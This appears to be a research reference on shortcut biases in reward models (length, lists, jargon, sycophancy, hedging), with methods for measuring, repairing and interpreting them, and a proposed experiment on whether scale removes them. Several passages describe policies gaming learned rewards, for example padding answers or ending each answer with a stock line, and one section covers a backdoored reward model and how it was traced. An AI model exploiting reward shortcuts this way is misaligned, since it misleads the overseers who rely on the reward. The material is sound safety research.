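For example, suppose a reward model adds 0.2 points for a positive tone and subtracts 0.5 for typos. A positive response with typos scores −0.3. Its negative rewrite has no typos and scores 0, so comparing these two suggests that a positive tone lowers the score by 0.3 points. A second rewrite is positive, has no typos and scores 0.2. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of 0.2 points.

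Reber and colleagues prove that the method gives the right average under two conditions. The side effects of rewriting must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the reward must add to the attribute's effect without interacting with it. Fixing typos probably meets the first condition. Changing length may not, because a rewriter that expands an answer may add facts, while one that shortens it may remove them. The second condition would fail if the reward model penalized typos more in formal answers than in casual ones.

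Adding an attribute can also have a different effect from removing it, so experimenters need to decide which effect matters to them. Because a language model writes both versions, the result may not hold for text that people write.

### Five biases in finished reward models

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues used the double rewrite to test five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy, and vagueness (broad claims in place of specific ones). For each feature, they had GPT-4o write pairs of answers to 100 questions, with more of the feature in one answer than in the other, and collected three human judgements of each pair. They tested four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the same preference data, and three commercial language models as judges.

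They report skew, the share of pairs in which the model prefers the version with more of the feature, and miscalibration, the share of pairs in which the model disagrees with the majority of the human judges. Both are needed because a model can match people's skew and still disagree with them on many pairs. For example, if people prefer the jargon-heavy version in 30 of 100 pairs and a model prefers it in 30 pairs chosen at random, the model disagrees with people on about 42 pairs.

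On average, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs. They preferred the version with lists in 89.5% of pairs and the longer version in 60.1%. The reward models' miscalibration exceeded 50% for vagueness and jargon, which is worse than chance. For lists it was only about 15%, because people mostly preferred them too. A strong preference for a feature is therefore evidence of a shortcut only if people don't share it. People favoured sycophantic answers in about 50% of pairs, and the reward models did so about as often, but the commercial judges favoured them in 75% to 85%.

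Some of the disagreement comes from the human judgements, which Bharadwaj and colleagues acknowledge are noisy. With three votes on each pair, the majority can go either way by chance when the two versions are nearly equal.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also looked for the source of the biases in 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one response used lists, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and for jargon the figure was 54.4%. On the edited pairs, the features correlated with the reward models' choices at +0.36 on average and with people's at −0.12. They conclude that reward models may amplify small imbalances in the data.

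Skew can't establish this amplification, because it counts wins and ignores their margins. A reward model that learned the training preference for jargon exactly would give jargon a bonus of ln(0.544/0.456), or about 0.18 points. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that bonus gives the jargon-heavy version only a 54.4% chance of winning. But if nothing else differed, the model would score that version higher in every edited pair, for a skew of 100%. Comparing the average score gap with the gap for a real difference in quality would show whether the model had exaggerated the preference. The same pairs could also be used to plot a reliance curve, because the four reward models covered a thirteenfold range of sizes, but the main results are averages over the models.

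### Repairing a reward model

Scale matters less if developers can easily remove a shortcut. Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to remove shortcuts directly. They took training pairs in which neither response had the unwanted feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response, and fine-tuned the reward models to prefer the original chosen response.

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. But it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The reward models had not favoured these two features more than people did, so training on the new pairs made them favour both too little. RewardBench scores barely changed, so they reflected neither the improvements nor the new errors.

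The new pairs always put the unwanted feature in the losing response, which trains the model to penalize it. Ties, in which two responses of equal merit differ in the feature, train the model to ignore it. Moya and colleagues show that some ties have much more effect than others. In their simplified setting, the effect of a tie is proportional to tanh(m/2), where m is the gap between the scores the model gives to the two responses. A tie with a gap of 2 points has more than seven times the effect of one with a gap of 0.2, and a tie with no gap has none. Selecting ties with large gaps reduced reliance on the feature by a similar amount with fewer ties than random selection.

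Both repairs require someone to name the shortcut. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, tried to avoid this requirement with a method called CROME. For each question, a language model lists the qualities a good answer needs, such as accuracy. It then rewrites answers to be better or worse on one of these qualities, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version. To teach the reward model to ignore everything else, CROME pairs two answers with an unrelated question and labels them a tie, since neither addresses it.

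Srivastava and colleagues report that CROME raised average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.3%, with larger gains on safety and reasoning, and also improved best-of-N selection. These gains don't show how much reliance on any one shortcut fell. A reward model could also satisfy the ties by scoring all off-topic answers equally while still favouring long answers to the right question. The method also depends on the language model's choice of which qualities count. In one example, conciseness is treated as a real quality, whereas the designers of another test might want length to make no difference.

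Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, change the loss instead of the data. Their method, PRISM, starts from a list of shortcuts that the developer wants to suppress. For each pair it computes a similarity K, which is close to 1 when the two responses match on those shortcuts and close to 0 when they differ widely. The loss is

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected) − λ₁K) + λ₂ · C,

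averaged over pairs, where λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two changes. Subtracting λ₁K means that the model needs a larger lead on pairs that match on the shortcuts, which are the pairs where the shortcuts can't explain the label. C is the sum of the squared correlations between the reward and each shortcut. If the reward correlates at 0.5 with length and 0.2 with an agreeable tone, C is 0.29.

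Ye and colleagues report better accuracy on unfamiliar preference data and policies that rely less on shortcuts. But C penalizes every correlation, including legitimate ones. If thorough answers are both longer and better, an accurate reward will correlate with length, and reducing C to zero would make it less accurate.

In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) give less weight to training pairs that seem to teach shortcuts. During training, simple rules change the formatting, wording or tone of the preferred response while keeping its content. If the edit greatly changes that response's score lead over the rejected one, or reverses the preference, the method reduces the pair's weight to as little as a tenth. The team trained reward models from two Qwen3 networks on the same preference data and tested them on RM-Bench's easy pairs, where style favours the right answer, and its hard pairs,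 where style favours the wrong one.

| Reward model | Easy | Hard | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, ordinary training | 91.3 | 41.3 | 50.0 |
| 4 billion parameters, DynaCF | 91.1 | 50.0 | 41.1 |
| 8 billion parameters, ordinary training | 90.3 | 49.8 | 40.5 |
| 8 billion parameters, DynaCF | 90.4 | 54.4 | 36.0 |

DynaCF reduced the gap by 9 points in the smaller model and 4.5 in the larger one, so most of the reliance on style remained. Doubling the network's size reduced the gap about as much as DynaCF did at 4 billion parameters. This supports the optimists, but the comparison covers only two sizes, and the larger model also trained on longer texts.

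Computing the weights only once, before reward training, lowered accuracy on hard pairs to 38.5%, below the 41.3% from ordinary training. The researchers explain that the model comes to rely on shortcuts during reward training, so measuring earlier identifies the wrong pairs. If so, probing a pretrained network won't reliably predict which shortcuts its reward model will use.

### Where the pressure goes after a repair

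A reward model can rely on several shortcuts at once, and suppressing one can lead a policy to exploit another. *Reward Bias Substitution* trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama chat model with a public reward model, subtracting a penalty from the reward for every token the chat model wrote. Its answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident in tone. Accuracy fell on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, but did not change on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed where they had been before training, so the penalty caused the shift. The result held across four random seeds.

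Confidence can rise even if the reward's bonus for it stays the same. Suppose the reward adds 0.6 points for each standard deviation of length and 0.3 for each standard deviation of confidence, and longer answers tend to hedge more, with a correlation of −0.5 between length and confidence. Training usually also penalizes the policy for moving away from its starting point. With a penalty of strength 1 and features that follow a bell curve, the average shifts are

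length: 0.6 + (−0.5 × 0.3) = 0.45,

confidence: 0.3 + (−0.5 × 0.6) = 0.

Longer answers hedge more, so the push towards them exactly offsets the bonus for confidence. If the developer removes the length bonus, the shifts become −0.15 for length and 0.30 for confidence. The policy then writes shorter, more confident answers, even though the bonus for confidence has not changed.

*Reward Bias Substitution* proves that no score on a fixed set of test responses can distinguish a successful repair of a learned reward from one that displaces the problem onto another shortcut or one that overcorrects and lowers the true reward. This holds even if the testers know the true reward, because the difference appears only in the responses that the new policy writes. The problem also applies to methods that subtract a shortcut's direction from the network's activations.

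The paper reviews 30 published repairs and finds that none has enough reported evidence to show that it removed a bias instead of moving it to another feature. It recommends optimizing at least two starting policies against the repaired reward, by best-of-N sampling or reinforcement learning, and measuring changes in length, confidence and sycophancy alongside correctness. This would detect a shift only to features that the researchers chose to measure. If the bias moved to any other feature, the only sign might be a fall in the true reward, which nobody can compute for most real tasks.

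## Looking inside a reward model to see which features it uses

The tests described so far edit responses or training data and compare scores, so they check only the features someone thought to vary. Reading a reward model's activations might reveal others. It might also show whether a model that fails on conflict pairs lacks the human-relevant feature, represents it without using it, or uses it but gives more weight to the shortcut.

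A probe can show that the network represents a feature. Attribution, which divides a score among possible causes, can show that the feature is associated with the score. But to show that the reward model uses the feature, an experimenter has to change the network's activations or weights and recompute the score.

### Reading a feature with a probe

The simplest probe is a difference of means. The experimenter averages the activations h of responses that have a feature, does the same for matched responses that lack it, and subtracts:

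p = (mean of h with the feature − mean of h without it), scaled to length 1.

The product p·h then measures how strongly the feature shows up in a response. *One Bias After Another* fits such probes to the activations just before the head in five reward models. Three come from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, which applies the same training to different starting networks. The fourth is a Llama-based model that Malik and colleagues trained, and the fifth is an older model built on DeBERTa, a small language model.

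Length is very easy to read. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random example with the feature above a random example without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. For distinguishing long solutions from short ones, the AUC was at least 0.996 in the four newer models and 0.837 in DeBERTa.

The reward may still ignore a feature that a probe reads perfectly. If the head computes a weighted sum, r = w·h plus a constant, then the part of the reward that comes from direction p is

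(w·p)(p·h).

Suppose p·h is 3 for a long answer and 1 for a short one. If w·p is 0.4, length adds 1.2 points to the long answer's score and 0.4 to the short one's, giving the long answer a 0.8-point advantage. If w·p is 0, length adds nothing to either score, although the probe separates the two answers just as well.

A probe can also fail to find information that the network has. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) studies pairs on which a reward model's preference flips when both responses are reworded without changing their meaning. The researchers trained classifiers to recognise the flipped pairs from the activations of one layer. On harmlessness comparisons from HH-RLHF, classifiers that used the raw activations, averaged over each response, were right 51% to 56% of the time. Classifiers that used the same activations after a sparse autoencoder had transformed them were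 right 92% to 95% of the time. The autoencoder's only input is the activations, so they already contained the information. This result weakens the most direct test of the missing-feature view, in which a failed probe counts as a sign that the feature is absent.

### Features that go along with the score

Regression is the simplest form of attribution. In SEAL (Revel et al., 2025), a language model labels each response for a list of features, and a regression estimates how much the reward rises with each feature. The coefficients are called feature imprints.

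A feature's imprint depends on which other features are on the list. Suppose a reward gives 1 point for an accurate answer and nothing for a confident tone, and 70% of confident answers are accurate compared with 50% of hesitant ones. If the list includes confidence but not accuracy, confidence gets an imprint of 0.2 points, even though changing only the tone would not change the score.

A search over words doesn't need a list of candidate features. Christian and colleagues first published such a search in 2025 and used it to compare Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models. It ranks every possible one-word answer by its score. An exhaustive search has to stop at one word, because a vocabulary of 100,000 entries gives 10 billion two-word answers. It therefore can't detect a bonus for padding or a tolerance for faulty reasoning, which appear only in longer answers.

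Attribution can also be applied to what a reward model learned from its training data. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained the same reward model, built on a 1-billion-parameter Llama network, on 25 random subsets of the same preference data. Each preference pair was in 20 of the subsets and missing from the other 5. Their measure, counterfactual memorization, is

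(average probability of the right choice when the pair is in the training data) − (the same average when it is not).

If the models get a pair right with probability 0.95 after training on it and 0.35 otherwise, the pair scores 0.60, the difference between the two. The models can fit that pair, but what they learned from the other pairs doesn't lead them to the right choice.

To find out what such pairs have in common, Verhoeven and colleagues used language models to label each response for 84 features, then trained a small network to predict memorization from the data's records and the differences between the two responses. They used Shapley values, a standard way of dividing a prediction among its inputs, to attribute the network's predictions to the features.

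In PRISM, a collection of about 58,000 pairs of responses from 21 language models, one of the strongest predictors was which language model had written each response. The reward models favoured responses from certain language models, mostly the ones that people also favoured. When people rejected a response from a usually favoured model, the reward models tended to get the pair wrong unless they had trained on it. They also did worse when the same language model had written both responses. Knowing which model wrote a response is useful because better models write better answers on average, but it isn't enough to tell which answer is better in a particular case.

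The other strong predictor was the user's margin, the difference between the user's scores for the two responses. Reward models fitted high-margin pairs very well in training, but when these pairs were held out, the models did hardly better on them than on other pairs. Verhoeven and colleagues call this misallocated memorization, since a good reward model should get the obvious cases right without training on them. In PRISM, however, the training objective uses the margin, which may account for part of the effect.

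The results for length bear most directly on the dispute over convergence. The reward models predicted held-out pairs well when the longer or more complex response had won, but had to memorize conflict pairs, in which it had lost. They fitted these pairs in training and still preferred longer responses on new pairs. On the underdetermination view, a model that fits conflict pairs should rely less on the shortcut. But a network with spare capacity can store those pairs as exceptions, so training accuracy on them is weak evidence of how much the model relies on the shortcut.

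Verhoeven and colleagues acknowledge limits to this evidence. It consists of associations, and the labelled features explained only 33% to 63% of the variation in their measures. Each held-out estimate is based on five models. They repeated a smaller version of the experiment with a larger Llama network and reached the same conclusions, but didn't test networks of the size at which optimists expect reliance to fall.

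### Removing a feature from the activations

Once a probe has found a direction, an experimenter can delete it and recompute the reward. The deletion, called null-space projection, is

h′ = h − α(p·h)p,

where α = 1 removes everything along p. With a weighted-sum head, this lowers the reward by exactly α(w·p)(p·h). A response's score changes only if the head uses the direction.

*One Bias After Another* tests this on length with school arithmetic problems. For each problem, the researchers collected a short right answer and a wrong answer of similar length, about 170 to 180 words each, then had a language model rewrite the right one to about 480 words. A reward model that ignored length would score the right answer above the wrong one equally often whether the right answer was short or long. The table gives the percentage of problems on which each reward model scored the right answer higher,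 before and after the length direction was removed.

| Reward model | Short, before | Long, before | Short, after | Long, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | 45.8 | 46.6 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 78.9 | 75.9 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 84.5 | 81.4 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 75.3 | 69.8 |
| Malik and colleagues, Llama 8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 81.9 | 75.5 |

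DeBERTa can't tell right answers from wrong ones of equal length, and it does well when the right answer is longer only because it prefers length. The four newer models, whose developers curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, penalise verbosity enough to choose a wrong answer over a wordy right one. Some of the penalty may be justified, since a rewrite that nearly triples a solution's length can introduce mistakes. But deleting one direction recovered most of the loss in three of the four, so those three rewards do use length.

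On RewardBench 2, the four newer models' rewards correlate positively with length, at 0.27 to 0.47, even though the same models penalise wordy solutions in arithmetic. A correlation across many different prompts mixes the effect of length with those of subject and quality, so here it would have given the wrong sign for the effect of length.

In best-of-64 selection on new arithmetic problems, removing the length direction raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. Nearly all of the gain came from DeBERTa, which rose from 32.8% to 36.4%, while the other four models changed by 0.2 points or less. The rewritten solutions were far wordier than most of the sampled model's answers, so a bias that is large on edited pairs may matter little in selection. It could matter more in reinforcement learning, where training can move the policy away from its usual answers.

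Hedging had a larger effect. When the right answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", the models' accuracy fell by 22.6 percentage points on average, with drops ranging from 9.4 points in DeBERTa to 30.6 in the smallest Skywork model. The models also penalized hedging on wrong answers, where expressing doubt ought to help. On arithmetic questions, the Llama-based Skywork model scored the hedged version of a wrong answer above the direct version only 0.7% of the time. Removing the hedging direction raised that rate to 60.2% and brought the average penalty on right answers to within 4 points of zero in every model.

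The two Skywork models built on Qwen3 allow a rough comparison by size, since they share their training and the larger has thirteen times as many parameters. The penalty for hedging was 30.6 points in the smaller model and 23.1 in the larger, while the penalty for verbosity was 11.8 and 13.9 points, respectively. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but they suggest that some shortcuts can have smaller effects as models grow while others have larger ones.

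Deleting a direction can remove more than the feature it is named after. In one of the Skywork models, removing the hedging direction cut the average gap between the scores of right and wrong responses on RewardBench 2 from 20.2 points to 5.2, while accuracy barely changed. Hedging phrases are unlikely to account for three-quarters of that gap, so the direction probably also carries a more general signal of quality. Because the size of a reward matters in reinforcement learning, a policy trained on the edited reward could behave quite differently from one trained on the original.

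A related test measured whether the models favour high-confidence labels on right answers and low-confidence labels on wrong ones. Removing the directions for the confidence labels raised the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in one Skywork model, where it removed a bias, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another, where it removed useful information.

### Biases that one direction does not capture

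This treatment worked less well for sycophancy. When researchers added a user's wrong suggestion to questions that reward models had answered correctly, the models preferred the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing the direction for agreement with the user lowered this rate in some cases, such as from 36.5% to 16.0% for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on one set of questions. But the model also became less likely to accept a correct suggestion when its own answer was wrong, and the rate at which such suggestions corrected it fell from 57.0% to 16.8%.

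A further experiment suggests why. Classifiers trained to separate agreement with a right suggestion from agreement with a wrong one reached an AUC of only 0.49 to 0.77. The activations seem to contain a clear signal for agreeing with the user and a much weaker one for whether the user's suggestion is right. If so, deleting the agreement signal removes both the good effect and the bad one, and the reward has to depend on the combination of agreement and correctness. This fits the missing-feature view better than the results for length do, although a more complicated probe might find the combination.

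*One Bias After Another* also classes sensitivity to the writing style of particular language models as resistant to linear removal, but its evidence for this is weaker. The researchers measured how typical each response was of one language model compared with nine others, and found that this correlated with the reward at an average magnitude of about 0.1. They also tested how well a classifier could separate styles, but did not report how deleting a style direction affected the reward. In four of the five reward models, the AUC for style fell to about 0.54 after they removed one direction, much as the AUC for hedging did.

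All five reward models most strongly favoured the style of the same language model, Qwen2.5 7B, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.37. They started from different networks, so this is the kind of agreement that the optimists predict. They may agree on quality, if Qwen2.5 7B writes well, or on a style that is common in preference data, and we can't determine which from their agreement alone.

### Splitting activations into components

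A probe looks for a feature that the experimenter has already named. A sparse autoencoder instead rewrites the activations as a combination of many components, of which only a few are active at a time, and leaves the naming until later. In the version that two of the studies below use, the steps are

z = TopK(W(x − b)),

x̂ = Vz + b.

Here x is the vector of activations, and W, V and b are learned. TopK keeps the K largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training makes the reconstruction x̂ as close as possible to x. Because only K components can be active on any input, researchers hope each will represent one thing that a person could name.

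Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built the autoencoder into the reward model. Their system, SARM, keeps the first half of a Llama network, passes the activations of the response's last token through the autoencoder, and computes the reward as

r = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …

In the 8-billion-parameter network, this gives about 65,000 components, with at most 192 active. The attribution is exact because the active components add up to the whole score. GPT-4o named each component from texts that activated it. A component it described as calculations and programming has a positive weight, and one it described as harmful advice has a negative weight.

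Zhang and colleagues then multiplied the weight of a safety-related component by a constant. Scores for the preferred responses to safety prompts rose, while scores for other responses hardly changed. Since the score is a weighted sum of components, a larger weight had to raise it wherever the component was active. The experiment therefore shows that the component was active mainly on the intended responses, but not how much of the original model's treatment of safety depended on it. SARM also scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, slightly above the 71.8 of an ordinary reward model from the Skywork series, so readable components need not reduce accuracy.

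Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, applied an autoencoder to finished reward models that they had trained on about 102,000 safety comparisons. To find components related to safety, they compared each component's total activation on chosen responses, h⁺, with its total on rejected ones, h⁻:

s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C),

where the constant C stops rarely active components from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o rated the components with the largest scores for relevance to safety, and 32 of the 16,384 passed.

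Shi and colleagues tested these 32 components indirectly. They used them to rank the training pairs, changed or removed a small share of the pairs, and trained new reward models. Corrupting the labels of pairs chosen by the ranking lowered accuracy on safety by about 20 points and left accuracy on chat roughly unchanged. In the smaller model, removing the 4% of pairs that ranked lowest raised safety accuracy from 92.3% to 94.2%, while removing random pairs raised it to 93.0%. The components evidently identify the pairs from which a model learns safety. But each experiment trained a new network, so the results don't establish that the original reward depended on these components.

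*Preference Instability in Reward Models* has the best evidence that reward models use particular features, because the researchers changed components inside a finished model and measured the effect on its preferences. Earlier work had planted a backdoor in one of their models, so that a certain word in the prompt reversed its preferences. The researchers suppressed the components that the word activated most. This restored the right preference in 95.1% of the reversed pairs and kept it in 95.6% of ordinary ones. The same kind of edit to the raw activations restored it in 0.8% of the reversed pairs.

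The effect of rewording was much harder to undo. Suppressing the components that rewording activated restored only 26% to 44% of the flipped preferences, depending on the model, and lowered one model's accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 83.0% to 59.6%. The models' reliance on particular wording seems to be spread over many components that they also need for other purposes.

### When a component's name is wrong

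All of this depends on the names given to the features. In SARM, GPT-4o labeled one positively weighted component "ethical considerations" based on texts about privacy and respect. The component also activates on a stock closing line that invites the user to ask more questions. A policy could therefore earn some of the reward for ethics by ending every answer with that line. Scoring counterfactual pairs of answers with and without the line would show how much.

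SAFER's top component has a similar problem. GPT-4o described it as content that promotes harmful or discriminatory material and gave it the highest relevance rating. Its score s is +0.59, which means it was more active on the responses that safety annotators preferred. This would make more sense if the component responded to answers that point out harmful content and decline to go along with it. GPT-4o's relevance ratings exactly matched people's for more than 80% of 500 random components, but a rating can be right even when the description is wrong.

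Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, show that a wrong name for a feature can look convincing. They took 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions from the training of a reasoning model and fitted an autoencoder to a Llama network's activations on them. Some components separated the two groups cleanly, with a silhouette score of 0.79 (scores are near 0 for overlapping groups and near 1 for well-separated ones). "Features of good reasoning" would have been a natural name for these components, but it would have been wrong.

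Nagilla and colleagues then tested much simpler explanations. The silhouette score was only 0.005 on all 16,384 components, so the 0.79 came from choosing the components that separated the groups. A classifier that counted words and phrases, with no access to activations, reached an AUC of 0.75 to 0.83. Three surface cues alone (length, whether the reasoning section was closed, and whether the answer was in a box) reached 0.70, with a large margin of error. The answer was boxed in 99% of the high-reward solutions and 69% of the low-reward ones. An autoencoder trained on ordinary text did not separate the groups at all. The researchers conclude that most of the separation reflects whether a solution was complete.

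They applied their autoencoder to a language model, not a reward model, and each result comes from a single run. But the control carries over directly to reward models. Before calling a component "correctness", researchers should check whether length, formatting or a word count separates the same responses equally well.

### What a list of components leaves out

A list of readable components can be accurate and still omit an important shortcut. Zhang and colleagues could name only some of SARM's components, because many were rarely or never active on the texts they used. An autoencoder also reconstructs activations imperfectly, and if the reward model was not built around one, the part it loses may still affect the score.

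Selecting components can also hide shortcuts. Shi and colleagues used GPT-4o's ratings partly to discard components that separated chosen from rejected responses but had nothing to do with safety. That is sensible for finding safety features, but a test of convergence should examine the discarded components, since a component that predicts the label for no good reason may be a shortcut.

The natural check is to plant a feature and see whether people using the interpretability method can find it without being told what it is. None of these studies did this. The researchers who traced the backdoor knew the planted word and found the backdoor's components by comparing the same prompts with and without it. Their method could also highlight the word within a text, but only after that comparison. The probes in *One Bias After Another* also started from pairs built to contain the feature.

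Verhoeven and colleagues came closest to an open search, one that doesn't start from a list of features. They fitted a small autoencoder with 32 components to the differences between paired responses, using the language model their reward models started from. The results indicated that the pairs with the most memorization were ones whose preferred response was brief, sometimes a single word. This matches the known bias towards length, but nobody had planted the feature, so there was no known answer to check the result against.

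Without a blind test, we don't know how often these methods miss a shortcut. Even if analysts found eight out of ten planted shortcuts, a search that found nothing would be weak evidence that a reward model had none. The true miss rate would probably be higher than the rate in such a test. The backdoor was easy to suppress because one word strongly activated a few components, while sensitivity to wording was spread thinly and mostly survived. Shortcuts learned from ordinary preference data may be more like the sensitivity to wording.

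## A combined experiment and how to read its results

Reading a reward model's activations can show which feature it uses, but not which feature it would have used with different labels or a larger network. Planting a feature shows how the labels affect what the model learns, but only for that feature. An experiment that combines both methods could distinguish between the views on convergence, provided that researchers derive different predictions from each view before running it.

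### What makes an experiment decisive

Platt (1964) argued in *Strong Inference* that some sciences advance much faster than others because of their method. He said that researchers in the fast fields write down several rival hypotheses, devise an experiment whose possible outcomes each rule out at least one of them, run it, and repeat the process with the hypotheses that survive. One of his examples is benzene, a ring of six carbon atoms. Attaching two groups to the ring can give five different compounds if its bonds alternate between two kinds, but only three, the number chemists found, if all the bonds are alike.

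Platt proposed asking about any experiment, "what hypothesis does your experiment disprove?" Comparing large and small reward models on a public benchmark disproves none of the views in this dispute, because a higher score for the larger model fits the view that scale is enough, the missing-feature view, and the underdetermination view equally well.

Platt's article attracted severe criticism, according to *Strong Inference: rationale or inspiration?*, for idealizing the fields it praised and for its history and philosophy. The French physicist Pierre Duhem had already raised one philosophical difficulty when he argued that no hypothesis can be tested in isolation, because a prediction also depends on background assumptions, such as how the instruments work. A failed prediction shows that the hypothesis or one of the assumptions is wrong, but not which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's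 *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives Duhem's example of two theories of light. Light should travel faster in water than in air if it consists of particles, and more slowly if it consists of waves. Experiment showed that it travels more slowly, but Duhem replied that determined physicists could have kept the particle theory by changing another assumption. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended the point to all knowledge.

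Blaming an assumption is sometimes right. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and proposed an unseen planet, which led them to Neptune. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, they proposed another planet, Vulcan, but it doesn't exist, and Einstein's general relativity later explained the deviation.

If a large model favours padded answers, an optimist about convergence can blame poor tuning or say that the model is still too small. If a large model ignores padding, a sceptic can suspect that the training data contained conflict pairs nobody noticed. Either could be right, so the experiment needs a control for each explanation, and each side should say beforehand which results it would accept.

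Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) made this commitment in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, where they trained language models to reason in Greek. They wrote down their success thresholds before a final round of reinforcement learning. Obedience to the instruction to think in English then rose by 9.1 percentage points, which they reported as a real gain that fell short of their threshold.

### A proposed design

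The following design is this reference's own proposal, assembled from the methods of earlier sections.

**The true reward.** The reward models score answers to mathematics problems, half school arithmetic and half competition problems. A program checks the final answer and gives 2 points if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, regardless of length. Each preference pair contains one right and one wrong answer. A simulated judge chooses between them by the Bradley-Terry formula, so the right answer wins 88% of the time and the judge's errors do not depend on length.

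A language model writes solutions of similar length. To create the shortcut, a program adds about 100 words of neutral text to one answer in each pair, the right answer in ordinary pairs and the wrong one in conflict pairs. Because the program doesn't change the solutions, it can also make counterfactual pairs that differ only in padding. The test pairs use padding sentences that never appear in training, so a model can't score well or badly by recognising particular sentences.

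The reward models start from networks of 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters in two families, each pretrained by a different company. The experimenter trains each network on 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 labels, of which 0, 0.1%, 1% or 10% are counterexamples. The number of conflict pairs therefore ranges from 0 to 20,000.

| Labels | Fraction 0 | Fraction 0.1% | Fraction 1% | Fraction 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
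| 2,000 | 0 | 2 | 20 | 200 |
| 20,000 | 0 | 20 | 200 | 2,000 |
| 200,000 | 0 | 200 | 2,000 | 20,000 |

Because 200 conflict pairs occur at every label count, the experimenter can tell whether a model needs a certain number of them or a certain share. With five random seeds per setting, the grid requires training 360 reward models. Another 30 models serve as controls and train on 200,000 labels in which half the pairs are conflict pairs. Length does not predict the label in this data, so the controls show how well each network can judge correctness when no shortcut is available.

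**What to measure.** Every reward model goes through four tests.

1. Conflict-pair accuracy, on about 800 held-out conflict pairs. A second set of 800, in which the right answer is longer, exposes any model that does well only because it dislikes padding.

2. Reliance, as the ratio ρ from the section on model size: the score change from 100 words of padding divided by the score change from correctness. Both changes must come from answers to the same problem. As Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out, the Bradley-Terry loss lets a reward model add a different constant to its scores for every prompt.

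3. Internal use of correctness. The experimenter finds the direction in the activations that tracks correctness, using answers in which padding varies independently, then deletes it and rescores the answers. If the reward uses correctness, the gap between right and wrong answers should shrink. A probe on the pretrained network, before any reward training, shows whether the signal was there from the start.

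4. The true reward of a policy trained on the learned reward, recorded throughout training. The policy should be a new one that had no part in producing the preference data. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) found that changing how it built its reward models drastically affected policies trained afresh on the finished reward but left the original policy's performance unchanged.

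The controls answer the likely excuses:

| Excuse | Control |
|---|---|
| The network can't judge correctness | Reward models trained with half the pairs in conflict |
| Reinforcement learning failed to find good behaviour | A policy trained on the true reward |
| The policy would have drifted this way under any reward | A policy trained on random scores |
| Deleting any direction would have damaged the scores | Deletion of a random direction that removes as much of the activations |
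| The labels contained hidden conflict pairs | A program builds every pair and counts the conflicts |
| The network was too small | Both sides name a sufficient size before the experiment |

Kirouane and Petrocheilos used random scores in this way, and the behaviours they wanted to improve stayed flat under them.

The 30 control models and the 30 models trained on 200,000 labels with no conflict pairs should come first, because they separate the views best and running the whole grid at once would waste computing time. If the controls judge competition problems no better than chance, adding conflict pairs can't help on those problems, and the next experiment should teach the missing feature. If the controls succeed and the other 30 models follow padding, running the rest of the grid will show how many conflict pairs each size needs.

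### What each view predicts

The table sets the three views side by side. "No conflict pairs" refers to the reward models whose training data contain none.

| Measurement | Scale and pretraining are enough | Features are missing | The data do not choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the control models on conflict pairs | High | Near 50% | High |
| Accuracy on conflict pairs, no conflict pairs in training | Rises with size to the control's level | Near 0% | Low, or different between seeds or families, with no reliable trend in size |
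| Conflict pairs needed to match the control | Fewer as size grows, and none at 70 billion | No number is enough | Some at every size |
| Reliance ratio ρ, no conflict pairs | Falls to about 0 | Very large, because correctness barely moves the score | Well above 0, or scattered |
| Probe for correctness in the pretrained network | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds |
| Deleting the correctness direction, no conflict pairs | Closes most of the gap between right and wrong answers | Little effect | Little effect until conflict pairs enter the training data |
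| True reward of the policy, no conflict pairs | Close to that of a policy trained on the true reward | Low, even with a control reward model | Low, or rises and then falls, but good with a control reward model |
| Result that would refute the view | A 70-billion-parameter model follows padding while its control succeeds | The probe and the control both succeed | Every seed in both families follows correctness at 70 billion without conflict pairs |

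The experiment can refute the practical claim in the last column, that pretraining doesn't reliably lead a model to human-relevant features when other features fit the labels equally well. The mathematical claim would stand whatever the result, because a larger network doesn't make ambiguous labels less ambiguous.

"Follows correctness" also needs a threshold, which the experimenter should publish before training, because changing it afterwards would bring back the freedom that Duhem described. A reasonable choice is a conflict-pair accuracy within 5 points of the control's and a ρ below 0.05, meaning a wrong answer would need more than 2,000 words of padding to match a right one.

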